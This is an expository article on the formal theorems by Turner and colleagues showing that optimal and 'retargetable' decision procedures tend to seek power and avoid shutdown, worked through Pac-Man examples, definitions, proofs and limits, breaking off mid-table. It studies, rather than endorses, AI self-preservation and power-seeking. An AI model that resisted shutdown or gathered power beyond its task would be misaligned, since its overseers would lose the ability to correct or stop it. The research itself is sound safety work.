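# Retargetable decision-makers and power-seeking without optimality

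## Background: from optimal policies to redirectable ones

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping options open, because these help with almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and much of the worry that a capable AI system might resist its operators is based on it. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador answered that people who worry about this are projecting human drives onto machines. Nearly all of this early argument was informal.

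Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized the hypothesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and proved a version of it for agents that act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the optimality assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their theorem covers a much wider class of decision procedures. A decision procedure is any rule, planner or training process that takes an input and returns probabilities of bringing about various outcomes. The input that steers it, typically a statement of what the agent should aim for, is the targeting parameter. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing this parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Turner and Tadepalli showed that retargetability is enough to produce the tendency to seek power.

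### Rewards and optimal policies

The 2021 result belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it reward. At each moment the agent is in a state, which is a complete description of its situation. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the state consists of the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and which pellets remain in the maze. The agent picks an action, such as moving left, and the environment passes to a new state, possibly with some element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The states, the actions, the rule for moving between states and the reward function together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

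A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state. Its value is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over time, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γ^t. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted. A policy is optimal if, from every starting state, no other policy has a higher value.

Optimality is therefore relative to a reward function. A policy that is optimal under Pac-Man's usual score does poorly if the agent is rewarded only for dying in the first corridor. Turner and colleagues held the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked what the resulting optimal policies have in common.

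### Power, and the theorem of 2021

Their definition of power starts from ordinary usage. Money is power because it serves many purposes, and a person in restraints has little power because most purposes are out of reach. So Turner and colleagues take the power of a state to be, in essence, the value that an optimal policy can achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. Two corrections make the quantity better behaved. They subtract the reward of the starting state, over which the agent has no control, and they rescale so that the figure stays finite as γ approaches 1:

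POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of state s and V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy that starts there.

A small environment from the same paper shows what the formula measures. From its starting point the agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent collects the same reward r forever. The formula subtracts the first r and rescales, which leaves r, so the power of shutdown is the average of r, or 1/2. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can settle in whichever has the higher reward. The power there is the average of the larger of two uniform draws, which is 2/3. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay put in only one of them and must otherwise alternate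 between the two. For a very far-sighted agent the power there is 7/12, between the other two values.

These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one rewards shutdown, then shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues found a way to make claims about what optimal policies "tend" to do without a prior view of which reward functions are likely, even though such claims seem to need one.

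*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* groups reward functions into families called orbits. An orbit contains every variant of a reward function that can be made by relabelling the states, so its variants assign the same rewards to different states. The paper proves that if the options one action opens up contain a relabelled copy of the options another opens up, then in every orbit at least as many variants strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller one. If ties count in favour of the larger set, keeping it open is optimal for at least half of every orbit.

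This holds because swapping the values of two states can turn any reward function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises the use of such theorems in arguments about AI risk, gives an example using a simplified version of the model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The agent faces the two rooms and the shutdown state, and values shutdown at 3, each of the two settled states on the left at 2, and each on the right at 1, so it shuts down. If we swap shutdown's value with that of a right-hand state, the agent goes right, and if we swap it with that of a left-hand state, the agent goes left. A swap can always be undone, so it never turns two different reward functions into the same variant. The variants that favour shutdown therefore cannot outnumber the others.

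The theorem has two versions. One holds for every discount rate, but it requires an exact, step-by-step match between the smaller set of options and part of the larger set. The other applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the state or cycle of states where they end up matters, so the match needs to hold only between those final states or cycles. This makes the second version much easier to apply. It also implies that if an environment represents shutdown as a state with no exit, and the agent can reach other states where it could settle, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for most variants of any reward function.

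The paper's title is not true by definition, because an action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend a moment upgrading the device to reach that spot too. The upgrade adds power, but for nearly every destination the best plan is to go directly. The paper gives a similar case in which one action leads to power of 3/4 and another to power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. The theorem holds at forks, where each action commits the agent to its own region and one region contains a copy of the other.

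### The running example: Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost may be about to reach the player from the left. Moving left then ends the game at once, while moving right keeps him alive with thousands of later resting places still within reach. Turner and colleagues ignore the game's own score and show that, across the variants of any reward function on the game's states, average-reward optimal policies tend not to go left.

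Turner and Tadepalli cut the game down to three endings, and the rest of the discussion will use their version. Pac-Man can end by dying to the ghost, by eating a cherry or by eating an apple. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, {ghost}, and B the larger set, {cherry, apple}, which he can reach only by staying alive. A utility function gives each ending a number, and a maximiser picks the ending with the highest. Take the numbers 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to hand them out:

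| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | A maximiser ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

These six rows form one orbit, and the maximiser avoids the ghost in four of them. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's in the first row gives the third row, and swapping it with the apple's gives the last. The same swaps in the second row give the fourth and fifth. Each row in which Pac-Man goes to the ghost therefore yields two in which he survives, and these four rows are all different. Any three different numbers would give the same count.

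The example depends on the games having distinct endings. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the case where every game, won or lost, finishes on the same "game over" screen. Turner agreed that the average-reward result then fails, because a perfectly far-sighted agent can only end up in one place and has no reason to prefer a long life to a short one. Filan took this as a sign that such agents are a bad model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed and suggested looking instead at agents that care a good deal, though not infinitely, about the future. Under the theorem, then, agents tend to survive only because of what survival lets them reach.

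### Why optimality was a weak point

An optimal policy is a mathematical ideal. A program that beats every human at a game may still play far from optimally, and nobody can compute an optimal policy for tasks in the physical world. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that they expected their main conclusions to carry over to trained agents, but their theorem did not establish that.

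An appendix to the same paper shows that a definition of power based on optimal policies can overstate what a real agent can do. Some policy has a given person buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. The appendix gives a similar example, an environment with 10 to the power of 10^10 actions. If the agent goes left, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another, so it soon learns to reach both. If it goes right, one action leads to a third ending, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. By the paper's main definition, the right side offers more power because it has three endings rather than two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so the left side is better for it. To capture this, the appendix defines power relative to a function that takes a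 reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent actually knows about. The paper proves no general results about what such limited agents tend to do, but this function already has the form of a decision procedure with a targeting parameter.

The other gap was that the 2021 theorem covered only agents whose policies respond to the full state of the environment, as in a Markov decision process. It did not cover agents with a partial view, such as a robot with a camera, to which two different situations may look the same. The theorem was also brittle, because a slight irregularity in the environment's randomness can break the exact match between options that the proof requires. In the interview, Turner suspected that some weaker conclusion would survive small irregularities, but he had no proof.

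Turner said on AXRP at the time that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's view of the risk from real AI systems, because it assumed optimal policies and full observability. In the same interview, Turner mentioned unfinished work in which the tendency to seek power came from choosing among outcomes in general, with optimal choice as one case.

### From optimality to redirection

The concept of retargetability comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*. Flint proposes that an optimising system is one that moves from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. Examples include a ball rolling into a valley and a team of builders putting up a house. Retargetability is one of several ways in which these systems differ. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new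 target while leaving it an optimising system. A robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot is highly retargetable, since altering a few memory registers will make it carry the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change will make the ball roll to a different resting place. A tree falls in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all of its cells.

In a blog post later in 2021, Turner adopted the word, crediting Flint, and argued that the earlier theorems depended on the facts that a powerful agent can bring about more outcomes and that there are more ways to choose from a large set than from a small one, rather than on optimal choice. His main example was the satisficer, an agent that settles for any option that is good enough. A satisficer does not maximise anything, but its choices change to match when the utilities of its options are swapped,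 which is all the counting argument requires.

The idea became a chapter of Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), directly after the chapter on optimal policies. It was then published as the paper with Tadepalli, Turner's supervisor, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022. The formal notion differs from Flint's in that it covers only permutations of the targeting parameter and sets no limit on how small the redirecting change must be. It also requires that whenever a parameter leads to A, some suitable permutation of it leads to B, so one successful redirection is not enough.

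The 2021 paper left open whether an environment with a million relabelled copies of the smaller set inside the larger would produce a stronger tendency than an environment with one. Turner and Tadepalli showed that it would, and that the strength grows with the number of copies. With the ghost on one side and two fruits on the other, there are two copies, so the table divides four to two, where the original theorem guaranteed only an even split. The move away from Markov decision processes also means that outcomes can be things the agent observes, such as the final screen of a game, instead of complete states of the world. Some of the old restrictions remain, and Turner and Tadepalli could not yet see how to apply the result to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

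## The retargetability condition and the counting theorem

The four-to-two split in the Pac-Man table comes from the two swaps between the ghost and a fruit. Each swap turns every utility function that chooses the ghost into one that chooses a fruit, and the two swaps never produce the same utility function. Turner and Tadepalli turned these two properties into a definition and proved that every decision procedure that meets it shows the same kind of imbalance. The proof is a short counting argument, but the definitions need more care because slightly looser versions make the theorem false.

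### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Let Θ be the set of targeting parameters that a procedure can take. For each θ in Θ, f(A | θ) is normally the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A when its parameter is θ, and f(B | θ) is the same for B. A parameter favours A if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ), favours B if it is smaller, and ties if the two are equal. The theorem allows f to take any real values, not just probabilities.

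A permutation φ is a rearrangement of d items, and S_d is the set of all d! such rearrangements. The items can be the states of an environment, the screens of a game or, in the three-ending version of Pac-Man, the endings. Applying φ to a parameter gives a new parameter, φ·θ. If we list utilities in the order ghost, cherry, apple, then swapping the ghost with the cherry turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0). The orbit of θ contains everything in Θ that we can reach in this way:

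Orbit(θ) = {φ·θ : φ in S_d}, restricted to members of Θ

There are infinitely many utility functions on three endings, but each belongs to exactly one orbit, and no orbit has more than 3! = 6 members, so we can count within each orbit. An orbit has fewer than six members when values repeat. For example, the orbit of (10, 10, 0) has three.

Turner and Tadepalli then define what it takes for B to beat A "for most parameters", with strength n. For every θ in Θ, the following must hold:

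#{θ′ in Orbit(θ) : f(B | θ′) > f(A | θ′)} ≥ n × #{θ′ in Orbit(θ) : f(B | θ′) < f(A | θ′)}

In every orbit, at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. A single orbit in which more members favour A than B therefore refutes the claim.

Ties count on neither side of the inequality, so it can hold even when only a minority of the orbit strictly favours B. Suppose a maximiser picks at random between equally good endings. One of the three variants of (10, 10, 0) gives both fruits the top value and so favours B. The other two tie the ghost with one of the fruits, so A and B each have a probability of 1/2. No variant favours A, so the inequality holds for every n, although only a third of the orbit strictly favours B.

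### One permutation for all parameters

The simplest form of the condition uses a single permutation. A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B when:

there is a φ in S_d such that, for every θ in Θ, if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

Simple retargetability means that one fixed permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. The Pac-Man maximiser meets this condition because, if the ghost has the highest utility, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry gives the cherry the highest utility. Turner and Tadepalli's Proposition 3.4 states that in every orbit of a simply retargetable procedure, at least as many parameters favour B as favour A.

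It isn't enough for each parameter that favours A to have some permutation, perhaps a different one each time, that leads to B. Altering one of Turner and Tadepalli's toy procedures shows this. Its parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the permutations rearrange these six numbers. The rule picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with 2 turns the only parameter that favours A into one that favours B, so the rule is simply retargetable.

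The reversed rule picks B if the number is 6 and A otherwise. Each parameter that favours A can still be swapped with 6, yet five parameters favour A and only one favours B. The reversed rule fails the actual definition because no single permutation works for all five, since a permutation sends different numbers to different numbers and only 6 favours B.

Retargetability can hold in only one direction. With one ghost and two fruits, a maximiser is retargetable from A to B but not from B to A. The reverse would require a permutation that maps the four variants that choose a fruit to distinct variants that choose the ghost, and there are only two of those. A maximiser that chooses between a ghost and a single fruit is retargetable both ways, so Proposition 3.4 applies in both directions and every orbit contains as many parameters that favour A as favour B.

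### Several permutations at once

To get a ratio of n to 1, Turner and Tadepalli ask for n permutations. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each θ in Θ, we can choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three requirements. These apply to every member θᴬ of the orbit of θ that favours A:

1. Redirection: f(A | φᵢ·θᴬ) < f(B | φᵢ·θᴬ) for every i.
2. Admissibility: φᵢ·θᴬ belongs to Θ for every i.
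3. No overlap: φᵢ·θᴬ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j and θ′ is any member of the orbit that favours A.

Each of the n permutations redirects every parameter that favours A, and the results are all parameters the procedure can take. Two different permutations never produce the same result. The permutations can differ between orbits, but within an orbit the same n must work for every parameter that favours A.

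The admissibility requirement allows Θ to exclude some parameters. Simple retargetability has no such requirement because, as Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote, it assumes that Θ contains every permutation of each of its members. This assumption is often unrealistic. Turner points out in his thesis that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we know in advance that they won't choose certain ones.

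Suppose, for instance, that nobody would give the apple the highest utility in Pac-Man. Four of the six variants remain. Swapping the ghost with the cherry still works, because (10, 5, 0) becomes (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) becomes (0, 10, 5), and all four are in Θ. Swapping the ghost with the apple turns (10, 5, 0) into (0, 5, 10), which is not in Θ. The maximiser is now only 1-fold retargetable, and two variants favour B and two favour the ghost, where before it was four and two. If nobody would give the cherry the highest utility either, the two remaining variants both send Pac-Man to the ghost, and the condition fails. If we instead exclude only the variants in which the ghost comes first, every remaining variant favours B.

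One can also restrict the permutations instead of the parameters. A commenter on Turner's post about the Turner and Tadepalli paper reported that the parts of the argument they had used worked with any subgroup of S_d, meaning a set of permutations that contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two in turn. Restricting the permutations can make the orbits smaller and the comparison more specific. For example, if we allow only the swap of ghost and cherry, we compare (10, 5, 0) only with (5, 10, 0). This is useful when it seems fair to treat some outcomes as interchangeable but not others.

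### The proof

Theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. To prove it, let O_A be the set of parameters in a given orbit that favour A, and let O_B be the set that favour B. For each i, let φᵢ·O_A be the set we get by applying φᵢ to every member of O_A.

Each member of φᵢ·O_A favours B by the redirection requirement, lies in Θ by the admissibility requirement, and is in the same orbit because a permutation of a permuted parameter is still a permutation of the original. So φᵢ·O_A lies entirely inside O_B.

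Each φᵢ·O_A also has the same number of members as O_A, because a permutation can be undone and so never maps two different parameters to the same one.

Finally, the no-overlap requirement means that φᵢ·O_A and φⱼ·O_A have no members in common when i ≠ j. So O_B contains n separate sets, each as large as O_A. In symbols:

|O_B| ≥ |φ₁·O_A ∪ … ∪ φₙ·O_A| = |φ₁·O_A| + … + |φₙ·O_A| = n × |O_A|

Since the orbit was arbitrary, the inequality holds in every orbit, which proves the theorem. Proposition 3.4 is the case n = 1, where the no-overlap requirement holds trivially.

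In the Pac-Man example, O_A has two members and each of the two swaps maps them to a separate pair, so O_B has at least four. In the example with numbers from 1 to 6, O_A contains only the number 1. Swapping 1 with each of 2 through 6 gives five different numbers, so the rule is 5-fold retargetable and O_B has five members to O_A's one.

The proof uses only the fact that the permutations redirect every parameter that favours A. It doesn't require working out which parameters those are, or what the procedure does with any particular parameter. Turner and Tadepalli regard this as a main attraction of the approach, since it allows conclusions about procedures that would be impractical to run on every parameter. The difficulty is instead in showing that a given procedure meets the three requirements.

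### From a ratio to a fraction

The theorem compares the parameters that favour B with those that favour A. Lemma B.3 uses this to show that at least n/(n+1) of the whole orbit favours B or ties. Let a, b and t be the numbers of orbit members that favour A, favour B and tie. The theorem gives b ≥ n × a, so a + b + t ≥ (n + 1) × a, which means that at most 1/(n+1) of the orbit favours A.

The guaranteed share is a half for n = 1, as in the 2021 theorem, two thirds for n = 2 and about 99.8% for n = 500. The Pac-Man maximiser has exactly the guaranteed share, with four variants out of six, and so does the rule that picks A only for the number 1, with five out of six. But the guarantee includes ties, so it can hold for a procedure that is indifferent between A and B under most parameters.

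The count also doesn't measure how strongly each parameter favours one side. Suppose Pac-Man always goes to the ghost when the ghost has the highest utility, and otherwise goes to the ghost with probability 0.49 and to a fruit with probability 0.51. The two swaps still meet every requirement, so this procedure is 2-fold retargetable, and four of the six variants favour survival. But if we drew one of the six at random, Pac-Man would die with probability (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.49)/6 = 0.66.

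The same reader proposed a stronger condition that would exclude such cases, after noticing that the "most" relation can be cyclic among three options. The condition requires that if a parameter favours A by some margin, its permuted version favours B by at least that margin. B's total probability across each orbit is then at least as large as A's. A maximiser meets the condition because whenever it favours one side, the margin is 1. The procedure just described fails because a margin of 1 for the ghost becomes a margin of only 0.02 for the fruit.

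### When two permutations give the same parameter

Without the no-overlap requirement, the n sets inside O_B could share members, and the proof would count those members more than once. Turner and Tadepalli give a rule for which exactly this happens. It applies to Pac-Man's three endings, with the utilities 1, 2 and 3 in place of 0, 5 and 10. The rule favours A for the three utility functions that we can get from (1, 2, 3) by swapping a single pair of values, and it favours B for the other three. These are the results of applying the two usual swaps to the parameters that favour A:

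| Favours A | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 1) |
| (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 1, 2) |
| (3, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

All six results favour B, so both swaps meet the redirection requirement. But the two right-hand columns contain the same three utility functions in a different order, so the orbit has only six members, and they split three to three. The rule is 1-fold retargetable, and the theorem guarantees only an even split. Redirection alone is therefore not enough for a 2-fold tendency, which would require at least six parameters favouring B to the three favouring A.

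A maximiser avoids this problem because you can tell from the result of a swap which swap produced it. If a swap has turned a utility function that favours the ghost into one that favours the cherry, it must have been the swap with the cherry. Turner and Tadepalli give a more general test that ensures this. In the Pac-Man case, the test requires that if a parameter favours B, swapping the ghost with the cherry doesn't lower the value of f for the apple, and swapping the ghost with the apple doesn't lower it for the cherry. A maximiser passes, since an apple with the highest utility still has the highest utility after the other two endings trade places. The rule in the table fails because it gives the apple a value of 2 under (3, 1, 2) but 0 under (1, 3, 2), which is the result of swapping the ghost with the cherry.

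The no-overlap requirement is sufficient for the count but not necessary. For example, a rule could pick the ghost for (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5) and a fruit for the other four variants. The count is four to two, as for the maximiser. Only the three swaps of a single pair turn both ghost-choosing variants into fruit-choosing ones, and any two of these swaps produce one variant in common. So the rule is not 2-fold retargetable, although it has a tendency of strength 2. A procedure that fails the condition may therefore still have the tendency.

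### Procedures that always favour one side

Some procedures ignore their parameter. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples sends Pac-Man to the ghost whatever the utility function. Every parameter and all its permutations favour A, so permuting the parameter can't redirect the choice to B. The rule is therefore not retargetable, and the theorem doesn't apply. Its conclusion would be false here, since no member of any orbit favours B.

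Another of their examples picks one of the three endings at random, each with probability 1/3. It also ignores the utility function, but Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable. Pac-Man survives with probability 2/3 whatever the parameter, so no parameter favours A. The definitions require certain things of a parameter's permutations only if that parameter favours A. Since none does, the condition holds vacuously.

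A procedure like this is n-fold retargetable for every n, as is a rule that always picks the cherry. A rule that tosses a fair coin between A and B is n-fold retargetable for every n in both directions, since all its parameters tie. The theorem remains true in these cases because no multiple of zero is greater than zero, but a large n is then no evidence of how easily anyone could redirect the procedure.

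Turner presents the point in his thesis as a dialogue between Alice and Bob about an agent that draws a card from one of two boxes. Box A holds one card and box B holds two. Alice claims that most parameters will lead the agent to draw from box B. Bob objects that an agent can decide on a whim to ignore its parameter and always take the card in box A. Alice replies that an agent which ignores its parameter and draws a card at random is still twice as likely to draw from box B. Her claim fails only if the agent has a strong bias against box B. She adds that interesting agents don't ignore their parameters. For example, when a program learns to play Pac-Man, its reward function affects which policy it learns.

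The formal condition is therefore weaker in one respect than the ordinary sense of "retargetable". By the standard of *The ground of optimization*, a ball rolling into a valley is not retargetable. But if B is the bottom of the valley and A is the ridge above it, the ball ends up in B whatever parameter we pair with it, so it is retargetable from A to B by Turner and Tadepalli's definition. If we swap the labels, the ball always ends up in A and no longer meets the definition.

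In another respect, the formal condition is stronger. The reversed rule, which picks B only for the number 6, is easy to redirect in the ordinary sense, because anyone can get B by setting the number to 6 and A by setting it to something else. It still fails the formal condition because too few settings lead to B. Showing that people can steer a system to either of two results is therefore not enough to show that the theorem applies to it. The theorem can also apply to systems that nobody can steer.

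The definitions also don't mention the sizes of A and B. In the rule that picks A only for the number 1, A could contain a million endings and B just one, and the count would still be five to one in favour of B, because n there depends on how many numbers lead to each set. A larger B strengthens the tendency only if the way the procedure uses its parameter makes the extra outcomes available for swaps, as both fruits are for the Pac-Man maximiser. Procedures that depend only on expected utility use their parameter in this way.

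## Why decisions based only on expected utility are retargetable

To apply the counting theorem to a given procedure, we have to find permutations that redirect it and check that their results never overlap. Turner and Tadepalli do this once for all procedures whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. For these procedures, n is the number of copies of A that B contains, so we can determine it from the environment.

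### Options as lists of probabilities

So far, each of Pac-Man's choices has led to one ending for certain. In general, the result of a choice also depends on chance. An outcome lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If there are d outcomes, we can write a lottery as a list of d numbers that add up to 1. In the order ghost, cherry, apple, certain death is (1, 0, 0), and a 60% chance of the cherry with a 40% chance of the apple is (0, 0.6, 0.4). A utility function u is also a list of d numbers, so the expected utility of a lottery x is

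x·u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d

Under the utilities (10, 5, 0), the lottery (0, 0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.

An outcome can be a final state, a whole sequence of states or the receipt of a physical item. In the Markov decision processes of the 2021 paper, the list gives the discounted time the agent spends in each state, and x·u is the discounted sum of rewards. The entries of such a list don't add up to 1, but the results hold for any lists of numbers.

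A permutation φ rearranges a lottery just as it rearranges a utility function. Swapping the ghost with the cherry turns (0, 0.6, 0.4) into (0.6, 0, 0.4). If X is a set of lotteries, φ·X is the set we get by applying φ to each lottery in X. Two sets are similar if some permutation turns one into the other. B contains a copy of A if some involution turns A into a subset of B. An involution is a permutation that swaps some outcomes in pairs and leaves the rest alone.

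For several copies, we need involutions φ₁, …, φₙ that meet two conditions:

1. Each φᵢ turns A into a set Bᵢ that lies inside B.
2. Each φᵢ leaves every other copy as it was: φᵢ·Bⱼ = Bⱼ whenever i ≠ j.

In Pac-Man, the set {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {ghost}. Swapping the ghost with the cherry turns {ghost} into {cherry} without affecting the apple, and swapping the ghost with the apple likewise gives {apple}.

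Now suppose there are two ghosts and three fruits, and Pac-Man can reach any of the five for certain. One involution turns the two ghosts into the cherry and the apple. A second copy would need two fruits, so it would include the cherry or the apple, which the first involution turns into a ghost. B therefore contains only one copy of A, and the theorem guarantees only an even split. A maximiser that assigns the five outcomes different utilities picks a fruit under three fifths of the variants. When every outcome is available for certain, the number of copies is the size of B divided by the size of A, rounded down, so the guarantee can understate how often the decision-maker chooses from B.

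### EU-determined procedures

Let C be the set of all the lotteries the agent can choose from, and let p(X | u) be the probability that it picks one from X. The procedure is EU-determined if

p(X | u) = g([x·u for x in X], [c·u for c in C])

for some function g. The square brackets are lists in which repeats count but order doesn't, and g may also depend on how many lotteries X and C contain. In other words, the procedure uses the expected utilities and how many options there are, but not which outcomes the options lead to.

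EU-determined procedures needn't be sensible. If Pac-Man picks the option whose expected utility is closest to 7, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, he always picks the ending worth 5. That ending is the ghost in two of the six arrangements and a fruit in the other four, the same split as for a maximiser.

A rule that always picks the ghost is not EU-determined, since it depends on the label "ghost". Neither is a program that copies recordings of human players, because its choices depend on what those players did.

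### The theorem and its proof

Theorem A.13 concerns an EU-determined procedure that chooses from C. If B contains n copies of A via involutions φ₁, …, φₙ that each leave C as a whole unchanged, then in every orbit at least n times as many utility functions favour B as favour A.

Permuting the lotteries and the utilities together leaves every expected utility the same, because x·u is then a sum of the same terms in a different order. For example, the lottery (0, 0.6, 0.4) has expected utility 3 under the utilities (10, 5, 0). If we swap the ghost with the cherry in both lists, we get (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (5, 10, 0), and the expected utility is still 0.6 × 5 = 3. A permutation also doesn't change how many lotteries a set contains. So an EU-determined procedure gives the same probability after we permute X, C and u together.

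The second fact is that φᵢ·C = C, by assumption. The agent has the same options before and after the permutation, so we can leave C out and write

p(X | u) = p(φᵢ·X | φᵢ·u)

The third fact is that a larger set is never less likely than one of its subsets, since p is a probability.

Suppose that u favours A. Then

p(B | φᵢ·u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢ·u)

Both "≥" signs hold because Bᵢ is part of B, and the equalities hold because φᵢ swaps A and Bᵢ. Comparing the two ends shows that φᵢ·u favours B, so each of the n involutions redirects every utility function that favours A. The redirected functions are all admissible because the theorem allows every utility function as a parameter.

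We still have to show that two different involutions never give the same result. Suppose they did, so that φᵢ·u and φⱼ·v were the same utility function w, where u and v both favour A. Then

p(Bᵢ | w) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bⱼ | u) = p(Bⱼ | w)

The last equality holds because φᵢ turns u into w and leaves Bⱼ unchanged. So under w the agent is more likely to pick from Bᵢ than from Bⱼ. The same argument starting from v shows the reverse, which is a contradiction. In Pac-Man, the agent would have to be more likely to choose the cherry than the apple under w, and also more likely to choose the apple than the cherry. The procedure is therefore n-fold retargetable, and the counting theorem gives the ratio.

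Turner and Tadepalli's Lemma B.9 covers any procedure with the two properties used in the proof, namely that p(X | u) = p(φᵢ·X | φᵢ·u) and that larger sets are never less likely. Their Lemma B.7 is more general and allows some bias towards B. Suppose Pac-Man takes the cherry with probability 0.1, whatever its utility, and otherwise maximises utility. This rule isn't EU-determined, but it satisfies the conditions of Lemma B.7 because, after each swap, the fruit that has taken the ghost's place is at least as likely as the ghost was before.

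Some other procedures that aren't EU-determined also have the two properties. For example, an agent might avoid gambles by penalizing each option according to how much its utility varies. The variance of a lottery's utility isn't a function of its expected utility, but it stays the same when we permute the lottery and the utilities together, so the proof still works.

The two properties also limit the average probability that Pac-Man dies, which the counting theorem alone doesn't do. Since p(A | u) = p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u), the average of p(A | u) over an orbit equals the average of p(Bᵢ | u) for each copy. If A and the n copies have no lotteries in common, these n + 1 equal averages add up to at most 1, so the average probability of A is at most 1/(n+1), which is one third in Pac-Man.

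### Why the whole set of options must stay the same

The theorem is false without the condition on C. Suppose Pac-Man can go to the ghost, go to the cherry, or enter a tunnel that leads to the cherry or the apple with equal probability. Let A be {ghost} and B be {cherry}, so B contains a copy of A. Swapping the ghost with the cherry would make the tunnel lead to the ghost or the apple with equal probability. That option isn't available, so the swap changes C.

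With utilities 10, 6 and 0 and no tunnel, a maximiser picks the ghost in three arrangements and the cherry in three. The tunnel has the highest expected utility, 8, only when the apple is worth 10 and the cherry 6. Pac-Man then takes the tunnel instead of the cherry, so three arrangements favour the ghost and only two favour the cherry. The tunnel competes more with the cherry than with the ghost because it also leads to fruit. To apply the theorem, we therefore have to compare A with B and also check that the other options affect them equally.

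### Combining procedures

Mixing procedures that each have the two properties doesn't avoid the tendency. For example, an agent that maximises half the time and otherwise picks the option closest to 7 still has it. Lemma B.6 shows that if we combine the probabilities of such procedures with a function that never decreases when one of its inputs increases, the combination also has the two properties, so Lemma B.9 applies to it. Turner and Tadepalli mention weighted averages as an example, and also multiplying two of the values and adding a third.

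The half-and-half agent shows how weak the guaranteed conclusion can be. With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, it strictly favours fruit in only two of the six arrangements, those where the ghost is worth 0. In the other four, the ghost is worth 10 or 5 and the agent ties, because one half of the mixture goes to the ghost and the other to a fruit. The tendency still holds because no arrangement favours the ghost.

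Mixing retargetable procedures that lack the two properties can reverse the tendency, so the mixture need not be retargetable. The earlier procedure goes to the ghost for certain when the ghost has the highest utility and with probability 0.49 otherwise. Suppose a second procedure goes there for certain when the ghost has the lowest utility and with probability 0.49 otherwise. Each favours survival in four arrangements out of six. But if we toss a coin to decide which one to use, the probability of death is 0.745 when the ghost has the highest or lowest utility and 0.49 when it is in the middle, so the mixture favours death in four arrangements out of six.

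The conclusion also fails if the bias towards A is strong enough. If Pac-Man goes to the ghost with probability 0.6 whatever its utility function, and maximises expected utility otherwise, death is more likely than survival under every utility function. If that probability were 0.1, the split would still be four to two in favour of survival.

Averaging also extends the results to cases where we don't know which utility function the agent will get. The targeting parameter is then a probability distribution over utility functions, and permuting the outcomes permutes the whole distribution. Lemma B.5 shows that if a procedure's probabilities don't change when we permute options and utilities together, their average doesn't change when we permute the options and the distribution together. The n-to-1 ratio then holds among the variants of the distribution, provided the average is well defined.

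### More outcomes without control over them

In the original example, Pac-Man can choose which fruit he ends up with. Suppose instead that he can't, and that staying alive gives him the cherry with probability 0.6 and the apple with probability 0.4. There are still two ways to survive and one way to die. But B now contains a single lottery, (0, 0.6, 0.4), and no permutation turns (1, 0, 0) into it. So B contains no copy of A, and the theorem doesn't apply. These are a maximiser's choices:

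| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Expected utility of staying alive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 | ghost |
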